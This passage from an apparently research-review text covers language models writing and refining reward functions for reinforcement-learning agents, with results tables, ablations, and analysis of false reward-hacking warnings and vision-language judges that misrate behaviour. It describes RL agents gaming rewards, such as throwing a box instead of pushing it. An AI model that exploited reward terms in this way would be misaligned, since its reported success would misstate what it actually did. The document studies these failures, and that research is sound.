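The reward-hacking warning fits the agent that walked in circles, which could collect about 10 points in a full episode but rarely succeeded. The plateau warning cannot appear in these experiments because a probe run has only 500 episodes.

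The thresholds miss milder cases. The reward with the bonus for holding the key reached 29% success in its first probe run, too high to trigger either the reward-hacking or the weak-shaping warning. Later versions did better, so by the published thresholds no warning should have appeared at any stage.

Haiku nevertheless removed the bonus, probably because the fixed list includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. The list also recommends tracking the agent's position if the shaping is too weak, and Haiku made both changes in its first revision.

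### Results of the refinement

The table gives average success rates over ten runs, including runs with human-written rewards. The LavaGap figures are the corrected ones.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
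| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement made a large difference on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly test navigation, it undid some of the harm done by the first draft, but the refined rewards still did worse than the sparse reward. On three harder tasks not in the table, refined rewards did slightly worse than one-shot rewards, and neither exceeded 8%.

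The headline KeyCorridor result of 86.7% is also less stable than it looks. The paper reruns the standard procedure on that task as the baseline for several other experiments, with three to five runs each time, and those baselines averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

### Separating the feedback from everything else

The refined agents had advantages besides the diagnosis. Haiku had more attempts, the system used more training episodes, and the fixed list contained good advice. Wang and colleagues ran controls for each.

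| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions with metrics and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three first drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full refinement | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The 4,500 episodes equal the maximum that refinement can use, including three probe runs. The extra training did not improve results with one-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 but raised them by almost 24 points on KeyCorridor, so part of refinement's gain on KeyCorridor may come from longer training.

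In the metrics-only condition, Haiku received the success rate and mean reward, along with a statement that the results were suboptimal and a request for a better function. On KeyCorridor, this did no better than training without shaping.

Adding the fixed list recovered most of the loss. On KeyCorridor, it raised success by 59 points over metrics alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 84. The warnings added another 16 points there and 10 on DoorKey-8×8, but both gains could be due to chance. The DoorKey-8×8 gap comes almost entirely from one run, in which the agent succeeded 1% of the time with the fixed list and 100% with the full procedure. Without that run, the average for the fixed list would be about 97%. The warning may have caused the improvement in that run, but one run is weak evidence.

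Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from advice that is the same for every function and needs no training statistics. Eureka's three rules are also fixed advice. If Ma and colleagues removed the rules about separate terms along with the statistics in their ablation, the missing advice may account for some of the 28.6% loss.

Selection is a strong rival to revision. For the best-of-three control, Haiku wrote three independent drafts, an agent trained on each for 500 episodes, and the best draft went on to full training. On DoorKey-8×8 the result was almost exactly what chance would predict. If 58.3% of drafts work and the rest fail completely, the probability that at least one of three works is

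1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93

and the measured success rate was 92.3%. The assumption that a draft either works or fails is reasonable here. When Wang and colleagues trained five agents on each of five reward functions, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on this task. Full refinement did better than selection on both tasks in the table, but neither difference was statistically clear. On UnlockPickup the two procedures tied at 24.3%.

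### The equal-budget population search

Wang and colleagues also compared refinement with a small search modelled on methods like Eureka. Haiku wrote two functions, the system kept the one with the better probe run, and Haiku wrote two revisions of it using only the metrics. The system then ran full training with the best function. Each of the four probe runs lasted 375 episodes. Including full training, the search used four calls to Haiku and 4,500 episodes, the same as the maximum for refinement.

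Both procedures started from the complete interface description, including the design advice. The population search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for refinement with warnings. On KeyCorridor, the averages were 61.7% and 46.5%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically clear, but nothing here suggests that the warnings helped more than keeping a second candidate.

This search also used metrics-guided revisions but did far better than the metrics-only control, probably because it had a better prompt and selected between candidates. A bad revision does no harm if the system can return to the earlier function, but the refinement procedure trains its final agent on the latest revision even if an earlier one did better.

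### A matched comparison on three models

In the headline results, the one-shot prompt was shorter than the revision prompts and lacked their advice. The matched comparison removes this difference by using the same first function, complete prompt and random seed for training in each pair of runs. One agent trained on the first function unchanged, and the other trained on the refined version.

| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | 95% interval for the difference |
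|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | −25.1 to 51.9 |

With six comparisons, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. None of the six was significant after the correction.

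The better prompt alone raised the average for Haiku's one-shot reward functions, written before any agent had trained, by about 21 points over the headline results on both tasks. Revising them brought no further improvement on KeyCorridor.

With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four runs out of ten and left the other six unchanged. The test computes the probability that the observed differences would all point the same way if their signs were random. With four differences, that probability is 2 in 16, or 0.125, and correcting for the six comparisons raises it to 0.75. No result with so few changed runs could have passed the correction, however large the improvements were, so the failure to pass doesn't show that refinement is useless.

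The pattern is plausible for Opus 5. Its first drafts were usually good, and refinement repaired the few that weren't. It would be practical to revise only after a poor probe run, as the 95% stopping rule already partly does.

### False alarms

An agent that is making good progress can trigger the reward-hacking warning, because high reward with little success sets it off whether or not the agent is exploiting the reward function. Suppose a function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door, once each. Halfway through learning, the agent does both in every episode but hasn't yet found the goal. Its mean reward is 1.0 and its success rate is zero, so the program reports reward hacking. If the bonuses were 0.2 and 0.3, the same agent would get 0.5 and narrowly avoid the warning.

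Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened on KeyCorridor, because removing the warning raised average success from 71% to 100%. The evidence is weak, since each average comes from only three runs. Removing the plateau warning lowered the average from 71% to 18%, even though that warning had never appeared, so the drop must be due to variation between runs.

Longer probe runs may reduce false alarms by giving the agent time to finish the task. On KeyCorridor, average success was 49% with probes of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. These are also averages of three runs, so the same caution applies.

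The clearest false alarms came from the two simulated robots that had to run or hop. The simulator has no success signal for these tasks, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every probe run, while the mean reward was around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. Every round of every run therefore triggered the reward-hacking warning, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward function.

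The measured damage was smaller than this suggests. Here the score is the average return per episode.

| Procedure | HalfCheetah (runs) | Hopper (hops) |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1,864 | 453 |
| One-shot | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refined with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refined with new warnings | 2,215 | 472 |

The false alarms may have lowered the running robot's score, but the hopping robot scored slightly higher with them. The results vary so much between runs that none of these differences is reliable.

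The new warnings use the trend in the return instead of the success rate. The program compares the two halves of the probe run and reports a declining return if the second half is more than 10% lower, or a stagnating one if the two differ by less than 5%. This stopped the false reports of reward hacking, but the program no longer detects real cases. An agent that gets steadily better at exploiting one reward term has a rising return, which triggers neither warning.

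For the hopping robot, the extra training mattered far more than the reward code. Without shaping, the return was 453 after 1,000 episodes of training and 882 after 1,600. The extra 600 episodes equal the number that refinement may use for its three probe runs with these robots. The choice of reward function accounted for only about 7% of the variation between hopping runs, so even a perfect diagnosis could have gained little, though the 7% estimate is very uncertain.

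### Faults that raise both numbers

The warnings for sparse tasks and Eureka's rules help only when a fault makes some training statistic look wrong. Reward flooding shows up as a high reward with a low task metric, and an inert term shows up as a flat line. Even then, the model may misdiagnose the fault, as GPT-4o did when it was given the results of a reversed collision penalty and changed only the weights.

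Training statistics don't reveal a fault that raises both the reward and the task metric. Suppose a humanoid moves forward at 3 m/s, either by running or by a series of squat jumps. If the reward and the metric both measure forward speed, the two gaits produce the same statistics. Even a better model couldn't tell them apart, because the summary it receives doesn't contain that information.

The choice of task metric therefore limits what reflection can correct. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* makes a related criticism, that Eureka automates reward refinement but relies on an existing metric to define good performance. Logging more quantities would help only if someone had thought of the right ones. For example, recording how long both feet were off the ground would expose the squat jumps but not a twisted torso.

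The statistics can make a fault look like an improvement. Eureka's reversed penalty for fast spinning falls almost to zero in the log when the hand speeds up well past the limit, as it would if the hand had learned to slow down. The number of successes had also risen, so neither statistic would have given GPT-4 a reason to check the code.

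## Watching what the trained agent does

A viewer can tell from a few seconds of video whether a humanoid is running or doing squat jumps, but the task metric often doesn't distinguish the two because it usually measures only the outcome.

The package-delivery task in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot, is to walk to a box, place both hands on it and push it smoothly to a target. The episode ends and counts as a success as soon as the centre of the box is within 10 cm of the target, measured horizontally. The check doesn't include the position of the robot's hands or the height and speed of the box, so a box flying over the target counts as delivered. The box is 80 cm wide but weighs only about 2.6 kg, which makes it easy to throw. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka's rewards led the robot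 to throw the box instead of pushing it, with a success rate of 95%.

### Written comments on a running humanoid

People can judge behaviour that the metric doesn't measure, as when a person told GPT-4 that a robot should let go of its cube. Ma and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Eureka's running humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and received a person's comment in everyday language instead of training statistics. The first three comments were about the gait, and the fourth was about the code. GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso while trying to stop the humanoid from hopping on one foot, and the person asked for it back. GPT-4 restored the penalty, but not a reward for torso height that it had removed in the same revision.

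Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower. Eureka normally selects policies by the task metric, which here was forward speed, so it would have rejected the one most students preferred. But all 20 students compared the same two policies, so the study doesn't show how often comments help.

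The comments improved the gait but didn't expose all the faults in the code. From the second version through the final one, GPT-4 included a faulty penalty for having both feet off the ground. The code calculates it from entries 54 and 55 of the robot's observations, but according to the simulator code in the paper, those entries hold the forces in the first two joints, and the force sensor readings only start at entry 75. The code also sums the result over all the robots training in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty regardless of what its own feet are doing.

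In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) replaced the task metric with human judgments. They argue that anyone who could write a good metric for a task like driving could probably write a good reward too. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of trained agents, choose the better one and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turns the choices into a score for each policy, and GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it revises the reward code. The resulting agents did better than those from earlier methods on driving, humanoid and robot-hand tasks. But each comparison takes a person about a minute, and every new batch of reward functions needs new comparisons.

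### The Reward Design Agent

Lee and colleagues gave the job of watching to a vision-language model. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in a loop of five steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the box and placing both hands on it. It then writes several reward functions with terms for these subtasks.
2. An agent trains on each function.
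3. The system records three episodes of each trained policy. GPT-5 receives images from each episode along with the values of the reward terms, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason.
4. The system averages the scores, summarises the recurring failures and keeps the function with the highest average.
5. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if necessary and revises the code to address the failures.

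The loop runs five times, with four reward functions per round on tabletop tasks and eight on humanoid tasks.

In one round on the package task, the robot pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 detected this and changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms. It also multiplied the rewards for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so those terms give almost no reward for pushing with one hand or none. RDA had already reached 100% success on this task while its behaviour still matched the instruction poorly, so the success rate could not have guided these later improvements.

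The new term still measures contact only roughly, because it scores each hand by its distance from the centre of the box's rear face. A palm pressed against the box 20 cm to one side of the centre scores 0.36, and a hand in the air 20 cm behind the centre scores 0.37.

### Agreement with the instruction

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four from HumanoidBench. They measured the success rate and how well the behaviour matched the instruction, which they call the alignment rate. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, watched videos of the trained policies and rated them from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). In the table, agreement is the average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

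| Reward | ManiSkill agreement | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench agreement | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 17% | 0.07 | 0% |

RDA had a clear advantage in agreement on the humanoid tasks, but a lower success rate than Eureka. It also succeeded less often than Eureka on two of the tabletop tasks, stacking cubes (67% against 100%) and inserting a peg (67% against 99%).

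Individual tasks show what the averages hide:

| Task | Eureka: success | Eureka: agreement | RDA: success | RDA: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver package | 95% | 0.29 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Lift peg upright | 100% | 0.46 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Basketball | 33% | 0.50 | 0% | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the two methods have similar success rates but very different ratings. An experiment on the package task and a charger-plugging task suggests that most of RDA's advantage comes from its analysis of episodes. Adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. But GPT-5 also received the values of the reward terms during each episode, so the images may not account for all of the improvement.

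Splitting the task into parts seems to have helped much less, raising agreement only from 0.82 to 0.84. In the same experiment, success rose from 83% to 100%, but the paper's separate results for the full system on these two tasks average about 83%, which would mean no gain.

### Errors in the model's judgement

The basketball result is almost certainly a rating error. A top rating requires the robot to achieve the goal, but RDA's policy got one without a single success. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Leaving this task out reduces RDA's lead in agreement on HumanoidBench from 0.23 to about 0.14.

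The ratings are also less precise than the paper suggests. It describes 60 ratings per task, but all 64 published scores match multiples of 1/24 rounded to two decimal places, as they would with six ratings per task. If there were only six, changing one rating by one point would move a task's score by 0.04.

Rating errors do more harm when the system uses the ratings to choose a reward. Suppose eight policies all deserve a rating of 0.6, and the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight ratings will average about 0.74, so the system will tend to pick a policy that the model has overrated. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the final evaluation to reduce this bias, but two models from the same company may well make similar mistakes.

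Contact is particularly hard to judge. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the robot's control program instead of its reward. The paper reports that, without task-specific guidance, the model could not reliably work out from recorded attempts how to correct contact failures.

### Few episodes and long training runs

RDA reviews three episodes per policy. If a robot falls on its face in one episode out of ten, the chance that at least one of the three shows a fall is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 episodes. The model also receives at most 20 images per query. If these are spread evenly over a humanoid episode of 500 steps, they are 25 steps apart, and a brief stumble can easily occur between two images.

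Recording more episodes would take little compute compared with training. A full RDA search takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task, mostly because every candidate needs its own training run. Testing fewer candidates would save time but give worse results. On the package and charger tasks, average success was 20% with one candidate per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight. Watching the agent therefore doesn't remove the need to train agents on many reward functions.

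### Missing terms for force and smoothness

A generated reward may leave out safety requirements that neither the instruction nor the metric covers. RDA's first printed reward for plugging in a charger has eight terms, for reaching, grasping, aligning, holding and inserting it. None limits force, speed or abrupt movement, so a robot that rams the charger into the socket can earn as much per step as one that inserts it gently.

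A language model may not write the right reward term even when the instruction asks for the behavior directly. The full package instruction says the robot should regulate the force it applies. The simulator gives the reward code access to the forces in the robot's motors, but GPT-5's first function doesn't use them. A comment in the code mentions modulating force, but the terms below it measure how fast the box moves and turns.

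Human-written rewards have similar gaps. To make robots move safely and smoothly, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) had to add three penalties to the rewards in ManiSkill3, the current version of that benchmark. With a for the action, v for the joint velocities and t for the time step, they are

smoothness = −‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖, jerk = −‖v(t) − v(t−1)‖, effort = −‖a(t)‖

Leaving out such terms can make a robot dangerous without affecting its usual scores. *ContactRL* (2025) studied robots that make physical contact with people they work alongside. When the robot was rewarded only for reaching the target, the contact force exceeded the study's safety limit of 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding a force term reduced this to 13%, with no change in completion time. Adding terms for jerk and for how the robot approaches the target reduced it further, to 0.2%. The researchers set the weights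 on these terms themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models leave such terms out.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, compared generated rewards with a system that adjusts movement penalties during training. On a simulated humanoid, their system lowered joint acceleration by 26 to 32% compared with Eureka, Text2Reward and ordinary PPO training. The reduction was similar for all three, so rough movement is not limited to generated rewards. The smoother policies also had shorter episodes, which on this task usually means the robot fell sooner. Each comparison used only three training runs per method, and the improvement did not carry over to another simulator or a different robot.

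### Faults that a video doesn't show

A vision-language model may even rate the rougher movement higher. Fu and colleagues had four models (two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rate the appearance of about 100 humanoid episodes. All four gave higher scores to movement with more joint acceleration, with an average correlation of 0.66. The researchers think the models treat large, energetic limb swings as a sign of confidence. Newer models may judge better, but a single image doesn't show acceleration, and a series shows it only if the images are close together in time.

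Small movements can involve large accelerations. A joint that swings 30 degrees to either side once a second reaches about 21 radians per second squared. A joint that trembles one degree to either side ten times a second reaches about 69, but the tremor would be hard to see in a video and invisible in images taken a second apart.

Force is even harder to see. A robot pressing a charger into a socket may look the same whether it pushes with 5 newtons or 100. Smooth movement doesn't guarantee a light load on the motors. In the longest training run by Fu and colleagues, their smoother policy moved the joints 35% more slowly than the comparison policy but used 6% more torque.

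The simulator has quantities such as joint acceleration at every step, so a program can check them without any images. Someone still has to choose the limits, and a limit that suits one simulator may not suit another, or even the same simulator with different settings. When Fu and colleagues made the physics calculation coarser in the same simulator, measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, even though the policy made the same number of decisions per second.
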